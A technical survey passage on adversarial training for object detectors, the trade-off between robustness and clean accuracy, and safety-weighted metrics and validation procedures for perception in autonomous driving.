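AdvProp keeps one set of statistics for clean images and another for adversarial images, and shares all the other weights. It computes the adversarial images using the adversarial set, runs each batch with its own set, adds the two losses, and updates the shared weights. After training, it discards the adversarial set, so the finished model is no larger or slower than one trained without AdvProp.

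A large classifier's accuracy on clean images rose from 84.5% to 85.2%, and its error score on corrupted images fell by 6.5 points. Smaller networks gained at most 0.4 points on clean images. Part of these gains may come from selection, because Xie and colleagues tried several attack strengths and reported each network's best result on the validation images. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) later modified the method to reduce the computation needed to generate the adversarial images.

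Chen, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Adversarial Learning*, adapted AdvProp to detectors. A detector has one loss for classifying objects and another for locating them, and a perturbation that targets both at once can be weak because the two gradients partly cancel. The method therefore generates one adversarial image against each loss and keeps the one that raises the total loss more. On COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs, it added 0.3 to 1.1 mAP on clean images and 0.8 to 3.8 on corrupted ones across six detectors. Starting from a classifier trained with AdvProp did not bring this benefit, so the adversarial images had to be part of the detector's own training.

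### Patch training in detectors, and attacks it left out

In *PBCAT*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained detectors on patches and faint whole-image changes together. Each labelled object had a 50% chance of receiving a patch. The software divided the patch into 64 cells and kept the half to which the loss was most sensitive. It then changed the rest of the image by up to four grey levels.

The tests used photographs of people with patches and rendered images of people in clothes with an adversarial texture or camouflage print. The clothes covered far more of the body than the training patches did, and nothing like them appeared in training. In each test, the attacker knew the retrained model. The table gives average precision for people.

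| Changes in training | No attack | Patch | Clothing texture | Camouflage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Faint changes only | 95.9 | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| Patches only | – | 35.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Both (PBCAT) | 95.4 | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

Training on patches alone gave no protection, even against the test patch. The combination worked well. It lowered the score on clean photographs by 0.8 points but raised the score on rendered people in ordinary clothes from 86.4 to 92.5. In a square box, the standard patch has 16% of the object's area. When Li and colleagues doubled the patch's sides and changed nothing else, its area rose to 64% of the object's, hiding most of what the detector is supposed to learn from, and the score against clothing textures fell from 50.8 to 24.6.

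Protection also depended on the detector. With the same method, the detector FCOS scored only 26.0 against camouflage, and DN-DETR only 16.8 against the clothing texture. Training FCOS on faint changes alone lowered its score against patches from 53.9 to 29.9. Training a detector to resist one kind of attack therefore may not protect it against another, and may even make it more vulnerable.

Training the main detector with this method took 44 hours on eight graphics cards, compared with 34 hours for training on faint changes alone. The method avoids a separate search by computing the gradients for the pixels and the weights in one pass, and by using each batch several times. But it needs a backbone (the part of the network that extracts features) that has already been adversarially trained on ImageNet. Li and colleagues left out the popular YOLO family of real-time detectors because no such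 backbone existed for it.

In *IPG*, Lee, Na and colleagues (2025) trained a YOLO detector against adversarial patches. Their method, *incremental patch generation*, works through small random samples of images and saves a patch after each. This produces patches about eleven times as fast as computing each one from the whole collection. They put 50 of these patches into the training images and kept half of the training data clean.

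On clean images, mAP at the usual overlap rule barely changed, from 65.8 to 65.5, but precision fell from 74.4% to 70.9% and recall rose from 59.6% to 60.8%. For every 100 real objects, the retrained detector finds about one more and raises four or five more false alarms, which the small change in mAP does not show.

The protection was narrow. The table shows the share of objects that the detector missed when a patch covered part of the image.

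| Patch in the test | Ordinary training | Patch training |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 52.5% | 17.8% |
| Patches from the training set | 62.1% | 16.2% |
| New patches, computed against the model | 62.1% | 58.8% |

The detector seems to have learned to handle random noise and the 50 patches in its training data, but hardly any new patterns designed to exploit its remaining weaknesses. The formula requires a new search for attacks as the model changes, but these 50 patches were fixed in advance, so this was not strictly adversarial training. That may be why the robustness transferred so badly to new patterns, although the detectors and tests differ too much from those in *PBCAT* for a direct comparison.

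Adversarial training can also fail when there are few training images. Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) had 780 for *ARMOR*, taken from a camera above a side street. They report that adversarial fine-tuning was highly unstable and gave bad results in every setting. Instead, they put patches of random pixels in the middle of each car, and in a second phase of training they also blacked out everything outside the labelled boxes. A third phase mixed the blacked-out images with ordinary ones.

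The tests measured each detector's average confidence in the cars, with 0.5 as the usual threshold for reporting one. Against patches computed with knowledge of the defence, ARMOR averaged 0.62, while the alternatives fell to between 0.14 and 0.30. On clean images, ARMOR averaged 0.92 and the ordinarily fine-tuned detector 0.96. The strongest of several further attacks brought ARMOR down to 0.48, just under the threshold. When patches computed without knowledge of the defence were printed and fixed to real car roofs, ARMOR averaged 0.75 and the ordinary detector 0.38.

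Average precision would have hidden most of this effect because it depends on how the detector ranks its boxes by confidence. Under the attack that cut the ordinary detector's confidence to 0.14, its average precision was still 0.95. The cars still ranked above nearly everything else in the image, but at a confidence threshold of 0.5 the detector would have missed most of them.

### What detectors lose on ordinary images

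The first two adversarial training methods for detectors lowered accuracy by about 20 mAP on clean images from PASCAL VOC, a standard collection of photographs, according to Xu, Chu and colleagues (2021) in *Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Self-Knowledge Distillation*. Later versions used weaker changes and kept clean images in the training set. The following results are for one detector on the same collection, where the attack changes pixel values by up to eight grey levels.

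| Training | AP on clean images | AP under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 54.9 | 7.2 |
| More ordinary training | 53.9 | 8.5 |
| Plain adversarial training | 53.1 | 13.7 |
| AdvProp for detectors | 55.8 | 10.3 |
| Adversarial training with a teacher | 56.1 | 14.8 |

Plain adversarial training lowered the original detector's score on clean images by 1.8 points. Further ordinary training alone lowered it by 1.0 point, so the adversarial images account for only 0.8. The method in the last row keeps a copy of the original detector as a "teacher" and penalises the new detector when its internal features drift from the teacher's. This eliminated the drop on clean images, but the detector still kept only about a quarter of its score under attack. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports a similar gap for RobustDet, a detector that switches to different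 weights when it classifies an image as adversarial. RobustDet scores higher than earlier methods on both clean and adversarial images, but its score is at least 20 mAP lower on adversarial images.

Adversarial training can reduce accuracy on clean images more in other perception tasks. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) studies models that recognise a location by matching a photograph to stored ones. After three epochs of plain adversarial training, the share of correct first matches on clean photographs fell by 9.5 percentage points for one model and 6.9 for another. With the paper's own method, it fell by 2.2 and 1.4 points. Every version of the model produced by plain adversarial training lost more than five points, so none would suit a developer who set that as the limit. If the developer accepts a loss of 13 or 14 points, plain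 adversarial training produces a more robust model than the paper's method.

A test on sharp, unaltered images may also understate the loss. On images with motion blur and no patch, Wang and colleagues found that ARMOR's average confidence was 0.65, compared with 0.95 for the ordinary detector. The difference on sharp images was only 0.04. Their masked backgrounds may have removed surroundings that help identify a blurred car, though they did not test this explanation.

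Giving clean images more weight in the training mixture only slightly shifts the balance between clean accuracy and robustness. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, doubling that weight raised clean accuracy by 0.7 points in one classifier and 0.4 in another. Accuracy against adversarial changes of eight grey levels rose by 1.4 points in the first classifier and fell by 1.6 in the second.

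### Why accuracy and robustness can conflict

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs an artificial task in which no model can be both robust and accurate. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The inputs are one strong feature, which equals y in 95% of examples and −y in the rest, and d weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1.

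If d is 10,000 and η is 3/√d, or 0.03, a single weak feature has the right sign only 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is wrong only when it falls at least three standard deviations from its mean in the wrong direction. A model that uses this average is right 99.87% of the time, compared with 95% for the strong feature.

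An adversary that can move every feature by 2η, or 0.06, can shift the mean of each weak feature from 0.03y to −0.03y. The average of the weak features then has the right sign in only 0.13% of examples. The strong feature is +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.06 cannot change its sign. A model that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without the adversary.

A cleverer combination of the features does not escape the conflict. Tsipras and colleagues prove that a model with an error rate of e on ordinary examples is right in at most a share

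0.95/0.05 × e = 19e

of examples under attack. With 1% ordinary errors the limit is 19%, with 4% it is 76%, and with 5% it is 95%.

For example, suppose the strong feature is wrong in 5% of examples, and a model errs on only 1% of examples without an attack. Even if all its errors fall among that 5%, the model must classify at least four-fifths of them correctly, which it can do only by relying on the weak features over the strong one. An attack makes the weak features contradict the strong one in the same way in the other 95% of examples. The model again relies on the weak features, which are now wrong, so it classifies at most a fifth of these examples correctly, or 19% of all examples.

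There is evidence that photographs resemble this task. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues found in *Adversarial Examples are not Bugs, they are Features* that features which predict the label well but break under small changes are widespread in standard image datasets. This supports the explanation that such brittle features cause the loss of accuracy in classifiers. Experiments on detectors have measured the loss but have done less to establish that brittle features cause it.

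### More data, and labels that stop being true

The theorem holds even with unlimited data, because the artificial task has only one strong feature, which is wrong 5% of the time. Real objects may have several strong features. If a pedestrian has three that are each right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent, a majority vote among them is right 99.3% of the time, and no faint change can reverse it. But a model may need many more examples to learn all three than to learn whichever brittle features happen to work. If so, part of the observed trade-off comes from too little data and will shrink with more data.

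Experiments with classifiers give this view some support. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) examined how accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, grows with model size and the amount of training data, including synthetic images. When the synthetic images were good, computing was best spent enlarging the model and the dataset at about the same rate. The prospects for reaching human performance were more favorable than in earlier work, but the projected amount of computing needed was impractically large.

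Part of the remaining gap came from the test itself. Some permitted changes altered the photographs so much that people no longer saw the original object, which made the label wrong. A model marked wrong on such an image may be giving the same answer as a person. The study's estimate of human performance is rough because only three people took part, but earlier work had found similar images in ImageNet, which has larger photographs.

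Adversarial training can improve accuracy on clean images when training data is scarce. Tsipras and colleagues saw this most clearly with handwritten digits, where adversarial training made a classifier more accurate when it had few training examples but less accurate when it had many. Faint changes don't turn one digit into another, so the permitted changes gave the classifier correct information that the small dataset lacked. The unstable results in *ARMOR* suggest that a detector trained on a few hundred street images may not benefit in the same way.

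### Over-invariance and uneven losses

If a permitted change removes an object, the model can become *over-invariant*, meaning that it ignores a change that matters, which is more dangerous than a wrong test score. With a limit of four grey levels, the search can brighten a dark pedestrian by four levels and darken the wall behind by four, erasing any difference of up to eight. In the earlier example of fog with 50-metre visibility, a pedestrian 40 metres away differed from the background by about two grey levels, and one 20 metres away by about ten. A limit of four erases the first difference, and a limit of eight erases both.

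Training then has two opposing effects. The detector learns to report people in empty fog when the search has erased a labelled pedestrian, and it learns to ignore faint figures when the search has drawn one on a road labelled as empty. It is unclear which effect is larger, and none of the detector studies above tested for either. Even so, these effects suggest that, for driving, a limit chosen for daylight photographs is too large for night and fog, and that developers should reduce ε where contrast is low.

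Losses may also fall unevenly on different classes. Suppose an ordinary detector recognises 99% of both trucks and cyclists. The strong features of a truck, such as its large rectangular outline, are enough for 99% on their own, while those of a cyclist are enough for only 85%. If adversarial training makes the detector rely on strong features, it loses nothing on trucks and 14 points on cyclists. When cyclists make up 5% of the objects, overall recall falls by just 0.7 points. (mAP would show more of the loss, since it gives each class equal weight.)

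This argument comes from the artificial task, and there is little evidence from detectors. Xu and colleagues report that their method with a teacher beat ordinary training in all 20 classes on corrupted photographs, which is evidence against a hidden loss in that case. But in two of the six detectors that Chen and colleagues trained, average precision for small objects fell by 0.6 points while the overall score rose. Differences of this size may be chance, but such a loss would matter to a carmaker because distant pedestrians are small objects.

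### When a patch becomes a cue

If a developer pastes patches only on people, every patch in the training set marks a person. The detector can lower its loss by learning that a patch means "person", just as it might learn to detect the seam around a pasted child. It would look robust in tests that put patches on people, but might report a person wherever a poster or sticker has a similar pattern.

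A detector can also work out the box from the patch if the patch always sits at the same place in the box, as Li and colleagues point out. They therefore placed patches at random positions within the box, but did not measure how much this helped. Their patches still never appeared on empty background, so a detector could still use a patch as evidence that some object was there.

The results of *IPG* may show this problem. On a strict version of mAP, the retrained detector scored 46.8 on clean images but 75.5 on images with patches from its training set, and about 75 on images with patches of random noise. Covering part of an image should make detection harder. The detector may have used the patches as a cue, or the patched test images may have overlapped with the training images. Lee and colleagues do not explain the difference.

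*ARMOR* gives a clear measurement, though for masked backgrounds rather than patches. After training with everything outside the boxes blacked out, the detector had learned that any visible region contains a car. On ordinary images it reported cars all over the background, and its average precision on clean images fell from 1.00 to 0.64. Mixing ordinary images back into training restored precision to 1.00 and kept the protection against patches. The equivalent precaution for patches is to also paste them on other objects and on empty road, with labels that show no person there.

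## Which perception errors are dangerous, and how are they measured?

A missed pedestrian is most dangerous when the car must brake immediately to avoid them. mAP, the score used for most of the results so far, does not account for how dangerous each miss or false alarm is. *Safety-driven metrics* weight each error by the harm it could cause, but researchers disagree about how to set the weights, and few have compared the resulting scores with collisions.

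### Two detectors with the same recall

A car at speed v that brakes at a deceleration of a after a delay of t needs a distance of

d = v × t + v² / (2a)

to stop. At 50 km/h, v is 13.9 metres per second. With a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², the car covers 6.9 metres before the brakes act and 16.1 metres while braking, or 23 metres in all.

Suppose two detectors each miss 10 of 100 pedestrians, so both have a recall of 90%. Detector A misses only people more than 40 metres away, and detector B misses only people within 23 metres. When detector A misses someone, the car still has at least 17 metres, or 1.2 seconds, to find them before it must brake. When detector B misses someone, the car is already too close to stop in time. Detecting people within 23 metres still matters because braking late reduces the impact speed. If someone steps out 15 metres ahead, the car hits them at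 about 35 km/h if the detector finds them immediately, and at 50 km/h if it misses them.

Retraining can shift a detector's errors closer to the car without lowering its average score. In the Korean digital-twin study, for example, DETR3D's mAP rose even though it became less accurate within 15 metres.

### Weighting by distance or time to collision

The simplest remedy is to give each object a weight w:

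weighted recall = Σ (w × found) / Σ w

where "found" is 1 for a detected object and 0 for a missed one. A common choice for w is 1 divided by the distance. If 20 of the 100 pedestrians are 15 metres away, 30 are at 30 metres and 50 are at 50 metres, detector A has a weighted recall of 94% and detector B 80%.

This needs only labelled distances, but it does not account for motion. *Time to collision* (TTC) divides the distance by the closing speed. For a car travelling at 50 km/h towards a pedestrian standing 23 metres ahead, TTC is 1.7 seconds. For another car at the same distance, travelling at 45 km/h in the same direction, it is about 17 seconds.

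Time to collision (TTC) assumes that everyone keeps their present speed and direction, which suits cars better than pedestrians. Someone walking along the kerb has no finite TTC until they turn into the road. Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving*, tested TTC and similar rules on simulated crash scenarios. TTC found only 3% of the pedestrians labelled as critical, while a rule that allows for sudden turns found 45%. A random forest, which is a classifier made of many decision trees, found 94% of critical objects of all types. But there is no standard definition of a critical object, so the researchers computed the labels from their own rules, and the random forest's result mainly shows that it can reproduce those rules.

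A more cautious version of TTC uses *reachable sets*, which contain every position the car or the pedestrian could reach within a given time. The TTC is then the earliest moment when the two sets overlap. This covers the person on the kerb, but it also flags many people who will never step out.

### Planning with and without the error

Another way to judge an error is to ask whether it changes what the car does. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, measure this with the *planning KL-divergence* (PKL). They trained a network on about 1.2 million vehicle paths from nuScenes to predict where a car will be at each moment of the next four seconds. Its inputs are a map and the objects around the car during the previous two seconds. The evaluator runs it once with the true objects and once with the detected ones, then compares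 the predictions:

PKL = Σ D(p_true ‖ p_detected), with D(p ‖ q) = Σ p × log(p / q)

The first sum runs over time steps and the second over possible positions. A perfect detector scores 0.

Suppose the car can only be waiting at a crossing or driving on at a given time step, and the network gives waiting a probability of 90% when it receives the true objects. If the detector misses the pedestrian on the crossing and the probability falls to 10%, D is about 1.8. If it misses someone far away and the probability falls to 89%, D is about 0.0005.

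The same formula covers false alarms. When Philion and colleagues placed a phantom object at each point of a grid around the car, PKL was highest for phantoms on the car's likely path. In a leading detector, MEGVII, the error with the highest PKL was a phantom directly in front of the car, which made the planner predict a stop.

Philion and colleagues compared PKL with human judgement but did not test it against collisions. They chose 75 scenes in which PKL and the nuScenes Detection Score (NDS) gave opposite rankings of how dangerous two sets of errors were. People's judgements matched PKL's ranking in 79% of 730 answers, though some comments suggested that participants had misunderstood the task.

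PKL responds to context that mAP leaves out. *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (2020) reports that MEGVII's PKL was 0.13 in scenes where the car stood still and 1.35 where it moved slowly, while its mAP was almost the same (0.49 and 0.51). The paper also notes that the planner receives no route, so at a junction it has no information about whether the car is about to turn. According to *Object criticality for safer navigation* (2024), evaluators compute PKL for each sample and take the mean and median. The median would hardly change if one sample in a hundred contained a fatal error.

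### Covering the side that faces the car

A detector can find a vehicle and still misplace its bounding box in a dangerous way. If a truck's rear is 20 metres ahead and the box starts at 22 metres, the planner treats two metres of truck as free road. A box that starts at 18 metres is also off by two metres, but it only makes the car stop early.

Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Safety of 3D Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving*, turned this into a requirement. Seen from the car, the predicted box must cover the whole object, and it must not be farther away than the object. The later version of their metric, *Uncompromising Spatial Constraints* (USC), multiplies two terms:

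USC = [area(P ∩ G) / area(G)] × [Π min(1, distance to G / distance to P)]^(1/3)

P is the predicted box and G is the true box. The first term is the share of the true box that the prediction covers in the camera's view. The second compares the distances to the two boxes at their nearest points and at their visible left and right corners. If the box at 22 metres covers 90% of the truck and all three distances are 10% too long, USC is 0.9 × 0.91, or 0.82. The box at 18 metres scores 1 if it covers the truck completely.

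A detector could get a perfect USC by placing every box just in front of the bumper, but the car would never move. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) therefore averages USC with NDS to form *NDS-USC*. USC applies only to objects that the detector found, so missed pedestrians lower NDS-USC only through the mAP inside NDS. That mAP doesn't weight them by distance, so the combined score would not distinguish detectors A and B either.

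### The braking that an error makes necessary

Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, express errors in physical units. The stopping-distance formula, solved for the deceleration, gives

a = u² / [2 × (R − u × t)]

where u is the closing speed, R the distance and t the delay. With the earlier delay of 0.5 seconds, a pedestrian standing 40 metres ahead requires braking at 2.9 m/s², and one at 23 metres requires 6. At 15 metres the figure is 12, more than a car's brakes can normally deliver, and Kaul and colleagues cap it at 10.

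For a missed object, the *maximum deceleration rate* (MDR) is the highest value of a during the miss, adjusted if the object is speeding up or slowing down. A third measure, *lateral evasion acceleration*, covers steering. A car that has to move y metres sideways in T seconds needs a sideways acceleration of 2y/T². In one scene, a missed vehicle ahead had the maximum MDR of 10 m/s² but needed a sideways acceleration of only about 0.5 m/s², so a gentle lane change would have avoided it if the next lane was free.

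False alarms need their own measure because an unnecessary emergency stop is also a hazard. Suppose two cars are travelling at 50 km/h, 14 metres apart, when the front car makes such a stop. If the second driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard, the cars collide, because the second car needs a gap of 21 metres. Kaul and colleagues score a phantom object by its *false speed reduction* (FSR), the average braking it would require multiplied by its duration. One phantom stayed about 20 metres ahead of a car for 19 seconds. The required braking never exceeded 1.6 m/s², but the FSR reached 7.2 metres per second, or 26 km/h.

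FSR can rank phantoms in the wrong order. A phantom that would have required mild braking of 1.46 m/s² over 12 seconds scored 17.5, while one that would have required 6.4 m/s² over 1.5 seconds scored only 9.5, even though short, hard braking is more likely to cause a rear-end collision. Some phantoms had an FSR of up to 200 metres per second, far more than a car could actually lose, so FSR is better treated as an index than as a real loss of speed.

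On nuScenes cars, the camera-lidar detector BEVFusion gave the fewest consequential false alarms, with a total FSR of 4,723, compared with 39,955 and 60,242 for two lidar systems. However, it had the highest total MDR, meaning it missed more objects that mattered. Part of this difference may come from the single confidence threshold that Kaul and colleagues used for all three systems, since a stricter threshold produces fewer false alarms but more misses.

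They did not test these measures in closed-loop driving and recommend them only for finding errors to examine further. Their filter for possible collisions uses reachable sets but no lane map. About 90% of the missed cars with a critical MDR on nuScenes were outside the ego vehicle's path, with a median sideways distance of more than 20 metres.

### Errors that last

A detector that misses every tenth frame has the same recall as one that misses ten consecutive frames out of a hundred, but the consecutive misses are far more dangerous. At ten frames a second, they last one second, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres. MDR does not capture this difference, because it keeps only the worst frame.

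*Check Your Blind Spots* (Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) counts whole episodes instead. A run of frames in which the car should brake but never does is one missed episode, and a run of unnecessary braking is one false episode. The method places hypothetical objects around the car, finds the positions where an unseen object would change the planner's action, and examines those parts of the image at higher resolution.

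They tested it in 465 closed-loop runs in the CARLA driving simulator. With a low-resolution detector alone, the car missed an average of 0.44 braking episodes per run and braked hard unnecessarily 4.25 times. With the second look, those averages fell to 0.28 and 3.07. Preventable collisions fell from 1.5% of runs to 0.4%, or from about seven runs to two. These collisions are too rare to show much on their own, but braking episodes are common enough to compare detectors.

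### One score for objects and lanes

The danger of missing a vehicle also depends on whether the car has correctly found its own lane. *EPSM*, by Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), combines object and lane detection in a score from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe). It builds on *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025), first presented in 2020, which penalises undetected objects in zones where a collision is possible and accounts for how long detection takes.

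EPSM gives each missed object a weight equal to its criticality times the severity of a possible collision. For vehicles, one part of the criticality comes from TTC:

C = 1 / (1 + exp(3 × (TTC − 2.5)))

This is close to 1 at one second and close to 0 at four. Other terms cover near misses and vehicles approaching from behind. For pedestrians, the severity comes from a statistical model of real accidents. With V as the car's speed in km/h and A as the pedestrian's age, the probability of serious injury is 1 / (1 + exp(−s)), where

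s = −2.99 + 0.0013 V² + 0.0286 A

The most dangerous object counts 16 times and the next 4 times, so that many correct detections cannot hide one serious miss. The object and lane scores are then combined as

S = 1 − {[(1 − S_object)⁵ + (1 − S_lane)⁵] / 2}^(1/5)

An object score of 0.2 and a perfect lane score give a combined score of 0.30, well below their average of 0.6. A final step lowers the combined score if a missed object is inside the detected lane.

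Several of these choices are hard to defend. For a 40-year-old, the model gives an 80% probability of serious injury at 50 km/h and 44% at 35 km/h, but EPSM treats any probability below 50% as no predicted harm to the pedestrian. It also treats a pedestrian as fully critical only within a circle whose size depends on the pedestrian's speed. The radius is typically five or six metres, which a car at 50 km/h covers in less than half a second.

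Gamerdinger and colleagues tested EPSM on 159 simulated crash scenarios, using statistical sensor models instead of real detectors. Mean recall was 95%, but mean EPSM was only 0.55. In one scenario, the object score fell from 0.74 to 0.04 as an undetected vehicle approached from the left, while the standard F1 score stayed between 0.76 and 0.93. This shows that EPSM responds to dangerous misses. But every scenario was designed to include a crash, so the test could not show whether vehicles with lower-scoring detectors crash more often.

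### Do the scores predict collisions?

*On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Schreier, Renz and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 lidar detectors in the same simulated car, each on 36 routes in CARLA. It compared each detector's scores with the number of collisions. Liao and colleagues made a similar comparison in an earlier study of USC. The table gives the absolute value of the correlation with collisions.

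| Score | Schreier and colleagues | Liao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Average precision | 0.903 | 0.699 |
| NDS | 0.907 | 0.806 |
| Average precision weighted by inverse distance | 0.955 | – |
| NDS-USC | – | 0.925 |
| Average difference between planned paths | 0.770 | – |
| Difference between their end points | 0.653 | – |

Weighting by distance and adding USC both improved the prediction, but ordinary average precision already did well in Schreier and colleagues' test. One reason may be that they tested each of eight detectors at two stages, after 36 and 72 hours of training. A half-trained detector is likely to be worse at every distance, so it will score lower on almost any metric. Safety-driven metrics matter more when two detectors have similar average scores but make different errors, as can happen after augmentation. The differences between correlations are also uncertain. With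 16 independent detectors, a measured correlation of 0.90 would be compatible with a true correlation between about 0.74 and 0.97.

Philion and colleagues argue that planner-based scores need no hand-chosen weights, because the planner learns from data which objects matter. Schreier and colleagues reply that nobody had shown these scores to predict driving performance better than mAP, and in their own test the scores predicted it worse. However, their test did not include PKL itself. It used scores that measure the distance in metres between two planned paths, and all the results come from one planner, PlanT.

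Other results also give reason to doubt that one planner can stand in for driving in general. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) proposes TIP, which measures how much an error raises the planner's own cost, and finds that TIP and PKL often disagree about which errors are serious. In one example where a perception error caused extremely abrupt braking, TIP changed sharply, to −115, while PKL changed by less than 1. Pham Cong and colleagues directly measured the effect of choosing image regions with one planner and driving with another. When a planner that assumes a straight path chose the regions and one that follows curves drove the car, the car took the intended action in 94.6% of frames on the Argoverse 2 dataset, compared with 97.5% when the curve-following planner did both.

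This dependence on the planner can help a carmaker, because the score describes errors that matter to its own car. But the carmaker has to recompute the score after every change to the planner, and if the planner ignores cyclists, missed cyclists will count as harmless. Hand-set weights don't change with the planner, but they contain assumptions such as EPSM's factor of 16. A developer can reduce both problems by also reporting plain recall within the stopping distance. If 20 of the 100 pedestrians in the earlier example are within 23 metres, detector A finds all of them and detector B finds half. The only assumptions are a speed, a delay and a deceleration, which anyone can check.

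None of these scores replaces a driving test. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) cites a simple model without vision that scored competitively on a leaderboard based on recorded data.

### Training on the dangerous errors

Developers can build the same weights into the training loss. Lyssenko, Pimplikar and colleagues (2024), in *A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving*, give each pedestrian a criticality κ between 0 and 1. Two-thirds of it comes from the TTC based on reachable sets and one-third from distance. They then change the *focal loss*, a common loss that gives less weight to easy examples:

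loss = −α × (1 − p)^(2 − κ) × log(p)

The detector assigns probability p to the correct class, and α is a constant. Raising κ from 0 to 1 makes the loss 2.5 times as large for a pedestrian with p = 0.6, but only 11% larger for one the detector has almost entirely missed, with p = 0.1. The change therefore adds the most weight to critical pedestrians whom the detector already partly recognises. Lyssenko and colleagues report that, with this change, two detectors missed fewer critical pedestrians on nuScenes without getting worse on the others. They did not test the detectors in a moving car.

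Liao and colleagues weight parts of an object instead of whole objects. Their *ego-centric IoU* (EC-IoU) changes the usual overlap between the predicted and true boxes by giving each point of the true box a weight of

(distance to the box's centre / distance to the point)^α

With α = 4, a car four metres long and centred 10 metres ahead has a weight of 2.4 at its near end and 0.5 at its far end. The detector therefore learns to be most accurate about the near end, which the vehicle using the detector might hit.

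Two camera-based detectors were trained normally, then trained for six more epochs with either their original loss or EC-IoU, so both versions of each detector had the same amount of training. Results are averages of three runs.

| Detector and loss | mAP | NDS-USC |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, original loss | 46.9 | 64.2 |
| PGD, EC-IoU | 47.6 | 65.4 |
| PETR, original loss | Not compared here | 64.1 |
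| PETR, EC-IoU | Not compared here | 64.8 |

When EC-IoU was added to SparseDrive, a network that learns detection and planning together, the average collision rate over ten training runs fell by about 30%, from 0.111% to 0.078%, while the detection score NDS fell from 52.4 to 51.5. A developer who selected models by NDS would have rejected the version with fewer collisions. These collisions are overlaps between the planned path and objects in recorded nuScenes drives, where other road users cannot react to the car. The absolute difference is also small, about three in 10,000, so the result needs confirmation in closed-loop driving.

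### Severe disease in medical imaging

A close equivalent in medical testing is sensitivity for severe disease. Suppose 100 patients have a disease, ten of them in a severe form, and two classifiers each miss ten patients. If the first misses only mild cases and the second misses every severe case, both have an overall sensitivity of 90%, but sensitivity for severe disease is 100% for the first and 0% for the second.

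In medical imaging, urgency matters in the way that time to collision does in driving. A slow-growing lesion that a classifier misses this year may still be treatable at the next screening, just as a car can still detect a distant pedestrian in the next frame, but a missed brain bleed may leave no time for another scan. False alarms also cause harm by leading to unnecessary biopsies or treatment, and their weight depends on how risky the follow-up is. Setting these weights is difficult for the same reason as in EPSM, because doctors have to decide how many unnecessary biopsies are acceptable for one earlier diagnosis.

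## How is a model trained on augmented data validated?

After choosing a metric that reflects danger, a developer still has to find out whether the synthetic data improved the model in real conditions. An apparent improvement may be misleading because the augmented model trained for longer, the generator was trained on data from the test streets, or the gain is no larger than the usual variation between training runs. Even a real gain at night can come with worse performance by day. A developer can check for these problems in a fixed order.

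### The procedure

Suppose a detector misses too many pedestrians at night, and the developer adds rendered night scenes to its training data.

1. Name the gap and the hazard before generating anything. Here the gap is unlit roads, and the hazard is that the car hits someone because the detector finds them too late for the car to stop. A developer who skips this step may generate whatever is easiest to render and then pick a score that happened to rise.
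2. Freeze a target test set of real, labelled night recordings. Daytime or synthetic test images would not reveal a failure in real darkness, which is the circular dependency described earlier.
3. Keep the test scenes out of reconstruction, generator training and label checking. Otherwise the detector may do well because it has already seen the test streets in another form.
4. Train a baseline on the real data alone, with ordinary augmentation and the same number of steps. This prevents the developer from crediting the synthetic data with the effect of longer training.
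5. Train both versions with several random seeds, to rule out a lucky run.
6. Compare the two by slice, using a safety-driven metric. A better average can hide more misses at close range.
7. Set the largest acceptable loss for slices on which the old model was already good, and require evidence that the actual loss is smaller. This step catches damage outside the gap.
8. Test the complete system in closed loop, where its actions change what the sensors record next. Some detection errors matter only in combination with the tracker, the planner and the brakes.

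BMW's safety framework also begins with the hazard. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company used it for a system that drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away from the road. The engineers first list the ways the vehicle could behave dangerously in each scenario, then collect data on the uncertainties behind each dangerous behaviour.

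Training with several seeds shows whether the augmentation method works, but each car will run a single network. Steps 6 to 8 therefore have to include the exact weights the developer intends to release. Choosing the seed that scores best on the frozen test set would inflate that score, so the developer needs separate validation data to make the choice.

### Leakage between generation and test data

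Test recordings can influence training even if no test image appears in the training set. If software reconstructs a test street and renders new views of it for training, the detector trains on that street's buildings, parked cars and lamp posts. A diffusion model trained on the test videos may reproduce parts of them. Filtering the generated images with a detector trained on the test set can also leak information.

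There seems to be no published measurement of leakage through a generator, but ordinary leakage between recordings can be large. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) examines map-drawing models such as MapTRv2. In nuScenes, about 80% of validation samples lie within 5 metres of a training sample, because the cars drove the same streets repeatedly. A model can therefore score well by recognising a place and recalling its map. When the researchers divided the data by location, only 0.9% of validation samples were that close, and the scores of some models fell by more than 45 mAP. Some design choices that had seemed important also mattered less.

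Object detectors probably gain less from familiar streets, since cars and pedestrians move. But a detector that has learned what a street looks like when empty may spot a person there more easily.

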